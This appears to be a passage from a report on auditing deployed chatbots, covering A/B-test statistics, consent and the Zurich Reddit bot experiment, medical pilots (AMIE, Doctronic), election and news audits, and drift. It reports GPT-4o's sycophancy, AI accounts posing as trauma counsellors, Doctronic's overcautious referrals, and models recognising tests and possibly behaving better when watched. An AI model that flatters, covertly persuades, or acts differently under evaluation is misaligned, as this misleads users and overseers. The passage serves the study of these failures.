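OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception and unreliability, as grounds for blocking a release even when A/B results look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers, announce even subtle updates and sometimes let volunteers try a model first. The first promise matters most because it allows a qualitative warning to outweigh a good A/B result. But the commercial pressure continued. In October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, a memo to staff set a goal of increasing daily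 users by 5% by the end of the year.

### Rare harms among a million users

Even if a harm is on the list, an A/B test may be too small to detect it. Suppose each arm has a million users, and the new version doubles the rate of some serious harm from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000. The company would expect about 10 cases in the control arm and 20 in the other. For counts this rare, the standard error of the difference is roughly the square root of the total:

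√(10 + 20) ≈ 5.5

10 / 5.5 ≈ 1.83

The usual threshold is 1.96, so the result falls just short of significance. The test would need about 2.35 million users per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting the doubling. Releasing the version to 800 million people would cause about 8,000 extra cases.

This calculation assumes that the company finds every case and never raises a false alarm. If an AI grader wrongly flags one user in 1,000, each arm has about 1,000 false alarms, and chance alone typically moves the gap between the arms by about 45, which hides a true difference of 10. Staff could weed out the false alarms by reading the roughly 2,000 flagged conversations, but only if the harm is visible in a conversation, and an injury or a hospital admission often isn't.

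Warning signs are more common than the harms themselves, so they are easier to compare. About 0.07% of ChatGPT users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, according to OpenAI figures in Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*. At that rate, a million users would include about 700 who show these signs, and a test with a million users per arm would have about an 80% chance of detecting a 16% rise in that number. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* cautions that small differences in measuring such rare events can greatly change the totals. A randomised comparison reduces this problem only if the grader is equally accurate on both versions' replies, and the grader in Fiedler's case study was not.

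### Safety limits and repeated looks at the data

Many companies build safety limits into their A/B tests with guardrail metrics, which must not get worse however much the main outcome improves. *A/B Agent* (2026), which describes a system for tuning online sales, shows why they are needed. The system's first strategy raised sales by 1.1%, but the guardrail metrics fell by an average of 0.4%. By the fifth strategy, sales were up 4.8% and the guardrails had risen by 0.3% on average. Each guardrail should have its own limit, because an average can hide a fall in one measure.

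How a company words the limit matters as much as the measure it chooses. The version with 20 cases against 10 would pass the rule "stop if harm is significantly higher", because the confidence interval for the difference, about −1 to +21 cases per million users, includes zero. It would fail a non-inferiority margin of, say, five extra cases per million, because the interval extends above five. But a harmless version would usually fail too in a test this size, because ruling out an increase of five per million takes about 6.3 million users per arm. Only the most popular products could apply such a rule to harms this rare.

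A/B results arrive continuously, so teams may be tempted to check every day and stop as soon as a difference is significant. Each extra check raises the risk of a false alarm. If two versions are identical, that risk rises from the usual 5% to about 14% with five evenly spaced checks and about 19% with ten.

One way to avoid false alarms from repeated looks at the results is to fix the length of the test and judge the result only at the end. *Inventory-Grounded Policy-Level Optimization for Training-Free AI Search* (2026) reports a shopping-search test that ran for 14 days with about 100,000 users per arm and no early stopping on significance. Another way is to use a stricter significance threshold at each look. With five looks, a common correction lowers the threshold from 5% to about 1.6%, which keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5%.

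A team should not wait until the end of a test to act on serious harm. If it checks for harm ten times without any correction, it would needlessly halt about one harmless update in ten, since half of the false alarms point towards harm. That seems acceptable for the sake of protecting users. The team should still apply the stricter limit before it declares the new version better.

### People and periods outside the test

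An A/B test normally records only what happens to users, so it doesn't count someone who receives a fraudulent email that a chatbot helped to write. The test can also cover people who don't use the product if the company knows who they are. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a four-week test at the Chinese retailer Alibaba, which randomly gave an AI assistant to 2,895 of 5,940 new customer-service agents and also collected ratings from the agents' customers. The agents handled about 2.56 million chats but received only about 390,000 ratings, and customers who leave ratings may not be typical.

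Harms can also spread between arms, as advice may have done among officers in the same Kenyan clinic. If users of a new version fill a website with false claims, people in the control arm will read them too.

Short A/B tests can miss harms that develop slowly. In its first statement on GPT-4o's flattery, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025, copied on its community forum), OpenAI announced changes to training and admitted that it had relied too much on short-term feedback. Flattery may please someone for a week but harm them over months. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalised and three died. Neither such reports nor a seven-day test can establish how many of these crises the chatbot caused.

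A company could keep a small random group of users on the old version for six months and compare them with everyone else. But OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, and at that pace a six-month comparison would measure the combined effect of several updates. The group on the old version would also miss any safety improvements in those updates.

Companies can also search real conversations for harms they did not list in advance. OpenAI describes a method in which a reasoning model looks for subtle signs in users' reactions that a reply did not help them, including signs the users would miss. This could reveal many unexpected faults, but it may work less well for sycophancy, because people who enjoy flattery give few signs that anything is wrong.

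### Published tests of safeguards

A company could use the same design to test whether a safeguard works, but developers seem to have published very few such tests. The clearest example from 2025 and 2026 is in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI trained GPT-5 to be less sycophantic, then graded random samples of replies from early A/B tests. Sycophancy was less common than with the latest GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. On a fixed set of messages, the sycophancy score fell by 64%, so the two methods gave roughly similar results.

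OpenAI calls the live figures preliminary and gives no sample size or confidence interval. GPT-5 differs from GPT-4o in many ways besides the training against sycophancy, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of that training. This problem is common in live tests. *Closing the Auto-Research Loop* (2026), about a search-ranking system, explains that the platform's A/B tests bundle many changes, which makes it impossible to trace an effect to any one of them.

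Outside researchers have tested safeguards on a much smaller scale. *Safety Nudges* (2026) reports a field study with 45 users of warnings that appear during a chat when a reply is, for example, overconfident or manipulative.

Ethical concerns explain only part of the shortage. Taking an existing safeguard away from a control group would be hard to justify, but when a new safeguard is tested, the control group keeps the protection it already has. Companies may also be reluctant to publish how often the old version failed.

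### Consent and the Zurich experiment

People in an A/B test have typically accepted terms of service that allow testing, but they rarely know when a particular test is under way. The main defence of not telling them is that the company would otherwise give the new version to everybody. Trying it on a tenth of users first exposes fewer people to a possible fault, and volunteers would differ from other users. This defence is reasonable for an ordinary update but much weaker when the company already suspects a specific harm.

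University of Zurich researchers experimented on users of the discussion site Reddit without their consent to learn how persuasive AI is outside the laboratory. Over several months, the researchers' AI accounts posted more than 1,700 comments in a forum with 3.8 million members where people invite others to change their minds, according to The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent*. Some accounts posed as a survivor of sexual assault or a trauma counsellor. Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* reports that another AI model inferred users' age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their old posts to personalise the comments.

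The researchers did not ask the forum's users for consent, and iAfrica reports that they falsely told the AI the users had given informed consent. The moderators found out only after the experiment and made it public in late April 2025.

The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's ban on AI comments but argued that the subject's importance justified it, according to eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users*. They also noted that a university ethics committee had approved the study. The university stood by that approval but gave the lead researcher a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). It later said that the results would not be published and that it was investigating, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

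The best argument for the secrecy is that it made the study realistic. According to a draft of the paper quoted by iAfrica, users never raised the concern that AI had written the comments, and researchers could hardly have learned this from people who knew. The draft also says the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones. That comparison is less reliable, because the human comments came from people who chose to reply, not people the researchers had assigned at random.

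Realism doesn't seem enough to justify the experiment. Without it, these users would not have encountered an invented trauma counsellor tailored to their personal details, so the researchers created the risk themselves. Other teams have studied AI persuasion, including covert persuasion over eight weeks, with people who had agreed to take part in research. The Zurich team could also have asked the moderators to announce that some comments in the coming months would come from AI, without saying which. Users would have been more suspicious, and the estimate of persuasiveness would probably have been lower, but anyone who objected could have stayed away.

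Companies could do something similar by telling users that they may receive a test version and letting them opt out. OpenAI's plan to let volunteers try some models first provides stronger consent, but people who sign up for early access are probably keener on chatbots than most users, so a model that does well with them still needs a randomised test on ordinary users.

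## Audits that grade a sample of outputs

An output audit needs far less access than an A/B test, which only the company that runs the chatbot can carry out. Anyone who can ask a system questions and judge the answers can estimate how often it fails. Broadcasters, charities, a Boston clinic and the state of Utah all ran such audits in 2025 and 2026.

### From a definition of failure to a rate

Auditors start by deciding what counts as a failure, and this choice can easily double the reported failure rate. In October 2025 the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, published a study of more than 3,000 chatbot answers about the news. Journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, serious sourcing problems in 31% and major accuracy problems in 20%, according to Castanet's *AI chatbots make mistakes with news content nearly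 half of the time*. The 20% figure is the most relevant for a reader who only wants to know whether the facts were right.

Tests of election information before the November 2026 US midterms differ even more. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG), a nonprofit, put real voters' questions to seven chatbots. The start-up Forum AI tested eight models, according to AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny*.

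| Test | What counted as a failure | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| IFPG, all questions | A clear factual error | 5.1% |
| IFPG, all questions | A clear error or a misleading claim | 10.9% |
| IFPG, how and when to vote | Inaccurate or outdated information | 13.9% |
| IFPG, how and when to vote | An error that could mislead a voter | 5.9% |
| Forum AI, election questions | At least one factual error | Almost 40% |

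Longer answers could explain some of the gap. If 2% of a chatbot's factual claims are wrong, an answer with two claims contains an error about 4% of the time, and an answer with 25 claims contains one about 40% of the time. Counting answers with at least one error therefore penalises a chatbot for giving more information. Auditors can instead count errors per claim, or count only errors that could do harm, as IFPG did when it counted errors that might make someone miss a deadline.

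Next, the auditors choose the inputs and decide which system to test. A chatbot combines a model with the company's standing instructions, filters and often web search. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, cite a count in which 57.3% of measures for responsible AI targeted the model and only 3% targeted the full system. They also reviewed 58 documents about audits that cover more than the model. About two thirds of these proposed an approach instead of applying an existing one.

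Once the auditors have drawn a sample, ideally a stratified one, graders judge it without knowing which system or person wrote each output. Hiding the source can take some work. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), physicians compared diagnoses and treatment plans from Google's medical chatbot AMIE with those of the patients' own clinicians. AMIE tended to list more diagnoses, so the researchers cut both lists to the same length. They also used an AI model to put all the plans into one format, and checked 270 of the results by hand. The graders still guessed the author correctly in 59% of cases (95% interval 49% to 69%), so these steps hid the source fairly well but perhaps not perfectly.

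At least two graders should read some of the same outputs, to check that the criterion means the same thing to both. The share of outputs on which they agree is a poor measure when failures are rare. Suppose two graders each flag five of 100 answers, but have only one flagged answer in common. They agree on 92 answers, which sounds good, although they disagree about nearly every failure. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

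kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two graders who each flagged 5% at random would agree 0.05² + 0.95² = 90.5% of the time. Kappa is (0.92 − 0.905) / 0.095, or about 0.16, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. A value this low usually means the criterion is too vague. The auditors should discuss the disputed answers, rewrite the criterion and grade the sample again. Brodeur and colleagues also had three physicians grade every case and used the middle score, which limits the influence of one unusually strict grader.

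Finally, the auditors report the failure rate with its confidence interval, the criterion, the mix of inputs, the date and the version tested. The interval matters most for comparisons between chatbots. A 10% failure rate has an interval of about 2% to 18% if it comes from 60 answers, and about 8% to 12% if it comes from 600.

### What no safety stops in 98 consultations allows

Some auditors grade a system's work with real users. AMIE, short for Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer, asks patients about their symptoms by text and suggests possible diagnoses. Between April and November 2025, 100 patients of a primary care clinic in Boston talked to it up to five days before an urgent appointment. A physician watched each conversation live on a shared screen, with instructions to step in if someone was at risk of harm, the AI caused serious distress, the conversation could lead to clinical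 harm, or the patient wanted to stop.

No supervisor had to stop a conversation. Two patients then missed their appointments, which left 98 for the analysis. By the rule of three, no stops in 98 conversations puts the upper bound on the true rate of stops at about 3%. The clinic had 1,452 urgent appointments during the study, so if all those patients had talked to AMIE, up to about 44 conversations could have needed a stop.

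Even that bound holds only for patients like those in the study. Clinic staff had screened out emergencies, and the researchers excluded mental health complaints and known pregnancies. Participants also had to use a computer or similar device instead of a phone, and they were younger on average than the clinic's usual urgent patients. These precautions were sensible for a first study, but they removed many of the people most likely to need a stop.

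Halfway through the study, after 50 conversations, the researchers replaced AMIE's underlying model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because the system had become slow. They expected little loss of quality. But if the two versions count as separate systems, each has only about 50 clean conversations, and the upper bound for each is about 6%.

Supervisors corrected some things without stopping the conversation. TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings*, which describes the version published in The Lancet, reports one hallucination (a false statement the AI made up) and five clinical clarifications. Brodeur and colleagues' earlier version describes only three remarks by supervisors, one of which corrected AMIE's claim that a past operation had not yet happened. The difference may come from what the team counted as a clarification. One hallucination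 in 98 conversations is a rate of 1%, with an interval from almost zero to 5.6%.

Some harm may also appear only after the conversation. One clinician thought a patient had become more anxious because AMIE had listed lymphoma, a blood cancer, as a possible diagnosis. Nobody had stopped that conversation. The study had no control arm, so it can't show whether such worry was more common than it would have been if patients had looked up their symptoms online.

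The study provides good evidence that supervised use of AMIE is feasible, and it justifies a larger study. It does not show that supervisors are unnecessary, because 98 conversations are too few to reveal the rare cases where a clinic would want a supervisor.

### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah is testing whether physicians can gradually stop checking an AI system's decisions. Since January 2026, a system made by the company Doctronic has handled requests to renew prescriptions for 192 drugs. It asks about side effects, allergies and other medicines, then either recommends a renewal or refers the patient to a physician. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew controlled substances. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out how physicians' checks thin out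 as cases accumulate:

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every decision, before the pharmacy receives the renewal |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

The agreement lists measures for moving between phases, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no minimum scores for them. Utah was stricter with a second company, Legion, whose system renews psychiatric medicines. That system must reach more than 98% agreement with physicians on the first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce.

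Legion's first pass mark allows at most four disagreements in 250 cases. A system would pass about 89% of the time if physicians disagreed with it in 1% of cases, but only about 13% of the time if they disagreed in 3%. The test therefore separates the two fairly well, though 250 cases are far too few to measure rare injuries.

Doctronic's early results would not meet Legion's standard. In the first five months, its system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. For the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The system referred the remaining 28% of cases to a physician, and physicians considered 31% of these referrals overcautious.

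A second physician then read the recommendations that the first had questioned. Counting approval by either physician, agreement rises to 97%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. But this step could only raise the figure, because the second physician saw only the questioned cases. Out of 100 recommendations, the first physician would approve 91 and question nine, and the second would approve six of those nine. If the second physician had read all 100 and been equally strict, they would also have questioned about six that the first approved, leaving only 85 approved by both. Kappa for agreement between the two physicians would then be about 0.27, which suggests that physicians differ quite a lot about when a renewal needs more information.

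The physicians could also agree with the AI when it was wrong, because they judged each case from the information it had gathered. If it failed to ask about a new symptom, they might not notice. They also work for Doctronic, although the state has begun an independent review. But when a physician asked for a laboratory result, the renewal would not necessarily have hurt the patient. In an update about three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents and rated the risk in the disputed cases as minor-to-moderate at most.

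The planned reduction in checks has met strong opposition. In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension and complained that nobody had consulted it beforehand. The state refused the next day. In its reply, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce argued that a physician was still approving every renewal. This answers the objection to phase one but not to the reduction planned after it. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) objects that in such pilots human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous".

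The numbers partly support that objection. Suppose that in phase three the system makes five dangerous renewals in a month. If physicians read a random 5% of the month's renewals, they have about a 23% chance of seeing any of the five (1 − 0.95<sup>5</sup>). At 10% the chance is 41%. Reading every renewal indefinitely would remove most of the saving, so choosing the sample more carefully would probably be better. The approved list includes blood thinners and heart rhythm drugs as well as vitamins and melatonin. Physicians could read most renewals of the first group and very few of the second without doing more work overall.

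Later changes to the system would also weaken the early evidence. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more requests, since physicians had found many referrals overcautious. The company also hopes to add more drugs. TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello of Stanford warns of such "scope creep", in which a vendor changes a tool after approval with less scrutiny than it faced at first. If Doctronic lowers the threshold for approval, the agreement rate from the first 250 patients will be that of an older, more cautious system.

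Seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in phase one. By October 2026 the state's programme also covered pilots by the companies Legion, Nolla and August AI, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026).

### The same questions, asked repeatedly

In reviews of real use, the failure rate may change because the patients have changed. Auditors can avoid this by repeatedly asking the system a fixed set of questions. Harder questions then cannot explain a change in the score, though the correct answers may have changed.

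The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked five chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. It graded the answers on factual accuracy, openness about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which includes balance on democratic questions. Most answers were reliable, according to Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, but some changed from day to day. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* reports that several models, when asked when England last won a major football trophy, answered 2025 on some days and 2022 on others. The correct answer was 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship, but a single round of questions could have recorded either year.

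The repeats also exposed errors that arose as time passed. On 15 September, DeepSeek's chatbot still named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. Google's Gemini made a subtler mistake when asked how many migrants had crossed the Channel in small boats in the first half of the year. It took the total up to 1 August, 14,526, and subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals to get 12,210. The subtraction is correct, but the answer includes people who arrived on 1 August.

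Asking each chatbot the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks produces about 1,540 answers per chatbot. That is plenty for measuring how much the answers to those questions vary, but 22 questions are a weak basis for estimating how often a chatbot is wrong about British public life in general.

IFPG's election test is also ongoing. The overall rate for questions about how and when to vote was 13.9%, but the seven chatbots differed widely. In October, about a third of Claude's answers were wrong or outdated, compared with about a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. When one user asked how to vote in Michigan's 4th congressional district, Claude gave registration deadlines that were later than the real ones. Someone who relied on Claude's dates could have lost the chance to register online or by mail.

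Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected that IFPG had done part of the work through an application programming interface (API), which developers use to send questions to a model automatically. A spokesperson told NPR that some of Claude's key safeguards may not have been active there. IFPG replied that it had compared API answers with answers from Claude's website in a separate internal study and found similar results.

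The same dispute arose in 2024, when researchers reported that Meta's Llama 2 had told Californians they could vote by text message. Meta replied that Llama 2 was a model for developers. When the company put the same questions to its public chatbot, most answers directed people to official sources, according to CBS News' *AI chatbots are serving up wildly inaccurate election information, new study says*.

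Both companies have a point, since instructions and filters can change an answer. But API results still matter to people who use other companies' apps built on the API. IFPG's comparison is a reasonable reply if it covered enough questions. Auditors could best settle the matter by sending every question through both routes on the same day and publishing both sets of answers. An auditor who can test only one route should use the public website, because that is what most voters see.

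Repeated tests can also show improvement. When the US group States United tested ChatGPT and Google's AI, error rates fell from 8.2% and 6.9% in the first round to zero in the second. But States United's *AI and Elections* reports that accurate answers were often incomplete and failed to direct voters to official sources. The criterion counted only false statements, so an answer that left out a required step could still pass.

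The news tests by the BBC and the EBU show how hard it can be to compare rounds of an audit. The first round, in February 2025, covered only Britain and found errors in nearly half of the answers, according to Markowska (2026), in *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC*. The second found significant problems in 45% of answers and involved 22 broadcasters in 18 countries and 14 languages. A Polish repeat presented in January 2026 had similar results. The rounds are good evidence that the problem is not limited to English, but they can't show whether chatbots improved during 2025, because the languages and graders changed along with the models.

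Refusals make the comparison even harder. Some chatbots refused to answer questions in the first round, but none did in the second, according to Reporter.gr's *Διεθνής μελέτη αποκαλύπτει σοβαρά λάθη και παραπληροφόρηση από βοηθούς Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης*. A chatbot that stops refusing difficult questions may give more wrong answers even if its knowledge has improved, so auditors should report refusals separately. An average over several chatbots can also mislead. Gemini had problems in 76% of its answers, mainly with sources, more than twice the rate of any other chatbot in the study.

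Physicians have graded medical answers in the same way. Draelos and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, put 222 patient questions to four chatbots and graded all 888 answers. The share of problematic answers ranged from 21.6% for Claude to 43.2% for Meta's Llama 3, and the share of unsafe answers ranged from 5% for Claude to 13% for Llama and GPT-4o.

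With 222 answers per chatbot, the 95% intervals are about 2% to 8% for the lowest unsafe rate and 9% to 17% for the highest, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. These models are now old, and the figures are a poor guide to current ones. The questions are still useful because physicians could put them to a new model and, if they applied the same criteria, compare the results.

### Changing one detail at a time

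A failure rate does not explain the failures. To find their cause, auditors can change one detail of an input, such as the patient's sex, and leave the rest alone. In this experiment on the system, the altered and unaltered inputs take the place of the two arms of a trial, and nobody has to act on a bad answer.

A patient can be in only one arm of a trial, but an auditor can give a chatbot both versions of the same case, so the two arms differ only in the chosen detail. If there are too many combinations of details to test them all, the auditor can choose each case's details at random. As in a trial, randomisation then balances the other details across the arms on average.

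Using the same cases twice also makes the test more sensitive. Suppose an auditor runs 300 cases with and without a remark that a friend thinks the symptoms are nothing serious:

| | Fails with the remark | Passes with the remark |
|---|---|---|
| Fails without the remark | 50 | 10 |
| Passes without the remark | 30 | 210 |

The failure rate rises from 20% (60 of 300) to 26.7% (80 of 300). Because both figures come from the same 300 cases, the auditor can ignore the 260 whose result stayed the same and look only at the 40 that changed. Of these, 30 changed from pass to fail and 10 from fail to pass. Run-to-run variation alone should change about as many in one direction as in the other. A split of 30 to 10 would be very unlikely by chance, so the remark almost certainly had an effect. If the two figures had come from separate sets of cases, the difference would have fallen just short of statistical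 significance.

In the Nature Medicine paper *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) used this approach to test ChatGPT Health, the health version of ChatGPT that OpenAI launched in January 2026. They ran 60 cases written by clinicians in 16 versions each, which gave 960 answers. The versions combined four details: the patient's race, the patient's gender, obstacles to getting care, and whether family or friends played down the symptoms.

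Playing down the symptoms multiplied the odds of a changed recommendation in borderline cases by 11.7 (95% interval 3.7 to 36.6), and most of the changes were towards less urgent care. The interval is very wide, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but even its lower end is a serious problem because relatives often say things like "it's probably just a bug" when someone is ill.

Race, gender and obstacles to care made no significant difference. As with a small trial, this doesn't show that the system treats everyone equally, and the researchers caution that their intervals don't rule out differences that would matter to patients.

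In the same answers, ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of the emergencies. It recognised classic emergencies such as strokes, but told some patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to see someone within 24 to 48 hours. The cases were designed to be difficult, so the 52% is not an estimate of the share of real emergencies that the system misses. The comparison between versions depends less on the choice of cases, because every case appears in every version.

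Auditors have to make sure they change only what they intend to change. Some of Gourabathina and colleagues' changes of tone may also have altered the medical content. Playing down symptoms raises a similar question, because a friend's opinion that someone looks fine is weak evidence, and a careful doctor might give it a little weight. Physicians should therefore grade both versions of a case, so that auditors can tell a reasonable adjustment from an error.

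An experiment on inputs can establish what changes the system's advice, but not what people do with that advice. If patients ignore a chatbot's advice to wait, the effect on their health could be much smaller than the effect on the advice.

### Unrealistic questions and AI graders

Test questions are often clearer than real ones. A clinician who writes a case includes the facts that matter, whereas Bean and colleagues' participants often left some out. A complete case also gives the system less reason to ask a question, though asking one might be the best response to a real patient. So a test may make a system look better or worse than it would in use. IFPG partly avoids this problem by using real voters' questions.

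An AI grader may share the errors of the system it grades. The UK's weekly payment to some asylum seekers was £8.86 until June 2025, when it rose to £9.95. In Full Fact's test, Gemini and Claude sometimes still gave the old figure as current. A grader that had learned the same outdated figure would pass those answers. The correction for a grader's mistakes helps only if people have graded some outputs of the same kind, because agreement between two models doesn't show whether their answer is true.

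Giving the grader the correct answer reduces this risk. In one exploratory analysis, Brodeur and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to grade the diagnoses that AMIE was considering during a conversation, although AMIE also runs on Gemini. They gave the grader the final diagnosis, which physicians had established from patients' records eight weeks later, so it only had to compare AMIE's diagnoses with that answer. For the study's main results, they relied on human physicians. Doctronic also plans to have an AI model review every patient conversation. This would cover far more cases than a monthly sample of 5% to 10%, but for most of them nobody will have established the right answer.

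### Known questions and models that recognise a test

Once a question is public, a developer can correct the answer to it without improving anything else. Full Fact published its 22 questions with model answers so that anyone can check its grading, but a company could now make sure its chatbot gets all 22 right. Such corrections needn't be attempts to cheat. After NewsGuard, a company that tracks disinformation, found chatbots repeating a false story about a Senate candidate, AFP tried again and the tools cited professional fact-checkers. The correction was welcome, but it doesn't show how the tools would handle the next false story.

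Auditors can guard against misleading improvements by keeping some questions secret and adding new ones of similar difficulty in each round. If, for example, the failure rate falls from 14% to 4% on the old questions but stays at 13% on new ones, then probably either the developer has fixed particular answers or the old questions were in the model's training data. If both rates fall together, the improvement is likely to be real. Outsiders can't check secret questions, so publishing each set after retiring it seems a fair compromise.

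Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured how well models could tell test conversations from real ones. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the models, would rate the test conversation as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. Newer models may well be better at this.

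A model that recognises a test may not change its behaviour, but if it is more careful when it suspects a test, the measured failure rate will be too low. Tests of dangerous requests seem the most prone to this error, because a tidy scenario that gives the model an obvious chance to misbehave is unlike most of what users write.

The best way to disguise an audit is to resample real conversations, as Williams and colleagues did at OpenAI when they had an unreleased model write the next reply in past ChatGPT conversations. The messages come from people who were not testing anything, and they are as vague and badly spelled as users' messages usually are, so little in the text can reveal the test. Developers also can't prepare for the questions.

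The method works less well when a system uses tools. Testing a model that searches the web or edits files requires a working copy of its surroundings, and that copy can differ from the real product or reveal that it is a simulation. Such differences explained most of Williams and colleagues' error about GPT-5.4's use of its web browser. The earlier part of each conversation also contains the old model's replies, so the test cannot show how the conversation would have developed with the new model from the start.

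Outside auditors also have difficulty getting access to conversations, because developers hold them and privacy rules limit who else can see them. Auditors could ask volunteers to donate old chats, but people are likely to leave out the most personal ones, where bad advice may do the most harm. A hospital that runs its own chatbot has easier access. It could remove identifying details from last month's patient questions and replay them to each new version before any patient uses it.

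## How often to audit, and what required audits examine

A hospital that tests each new version of its chatbot on last month's questions still has to decide what to do between versions, because an audit describes a system as it was when tested. The vendor may later replace the model, or someone may edit the standing instructions or connect the chatbot to a new tool, such as the appointment system. A server fault can spoil the answers even if the model stays the same. The users can also change. If the hospital opens a children's ward, more questions will be about children's doses, and the failure rate will rise if the chatbot handles them badly. Such changes over time, in a system's behaviour or its inputs, are called drift.

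### Three faults at Anthropic in 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three separate faults that sometimes made the company's Claude models give worse answers in August and early September 2025. The first began on 5 August, when about 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model started going to servers set up for very long inputs. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic across servers, which sent many more requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted.

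The other two faults came from updates on 25 and 26 August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The other sometimes removed the most likely next token from consideration. While trying to fix an older error in the same code, engineers had removed a workaround that was hiding a deeper error.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish these complaints from normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August and deployed a fix for the first fault on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began. Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), records the whole incident as resolved on 17 September.

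Anthropic already ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, made spot checks and tested updates on a small group of users first, but none of this caught the faults in time. Anthropic explains that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so test scores barely changed, and that the company had relied too much on noisy evaluations. Its privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. The token-selection fault was particularly hard to diagnose because the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and turning on debugging tools could change the result.

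The first fault was hard to detect partly because it was small. Suppose Sonnet 4 normally failed on 5% of a set of test questions, and misrouted requests failed 25% of the time. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the overall failure rate would rise only from 5% to 5.16%. By the formula for comparing two rates, a test would need about 295,000 outputs from before the fault began and as many from afterwards to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise. In the worst hour, when 16% of requests were misrouted, the failure rate would reach 8.2%, and about 940 outputs from each period would be enough.

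An auditor who tested a copy of the model on separate hardware would have missed the routing fault, however large the sample. The fault's frequency also varied by cloud service, with misrouted requests peaking at 0.18% on Amazon's and staying below 0.0004% on Google's. Anthropic has since promised to run its quality tests continuously on the servers that handle real users' requests.

The share of requests also understates how many people the problem affected. Once a user's request had gone to a wrong server, their later requests tended to go to the same server. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, during the affected period had at least one message misrouted.

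### Audits on fixed dates

The simplest schedule is a fixed date, such as every January. It is easy to budget for and enforce, but a fault can last up to 12 months before the next audit. If a fault is equally likely to arise at any point in the year, the average delay is six months, or T/2 for audits held at an interval of T.

That assumes that the audit always catches the fault. If each audit catches it with probability d, the average becomes

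average wait = T/2 + T × (1 − d)/d

With yearly audits that each have a 50% chance of catching a particular fault, the average wait is 6 + 12 = 18 months. Doubling the frequency of audits would halve the wait to nine months, and so would raising the chance of detection, d, from 50% to 80%.

Some faults start and end between audits. A fault that lasts 30 days, as Anthropic's first one did before the fix, has only about an 8% chance (30/365) of overlapping with a one-day audit held once a year. With quarterly audits, the chance is about 33%. Sampling stored conversations from the whole year avoids this problem, but the sample may include too few affected conversations. Of 1,200 conversations spread evenly over a year, about 100 would come from the month of the fault, and at the initial misrouting rate of 0.8%, only about one of those would have gone to a wrong server.

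More frequent audits cost more, so there is a best interval somewhere between very short and very long. If an audit costs C, faults arise λ times a year, and each one does harm worth h per year for as long as it lasts, then

yearly cost = C/T + λhT/2

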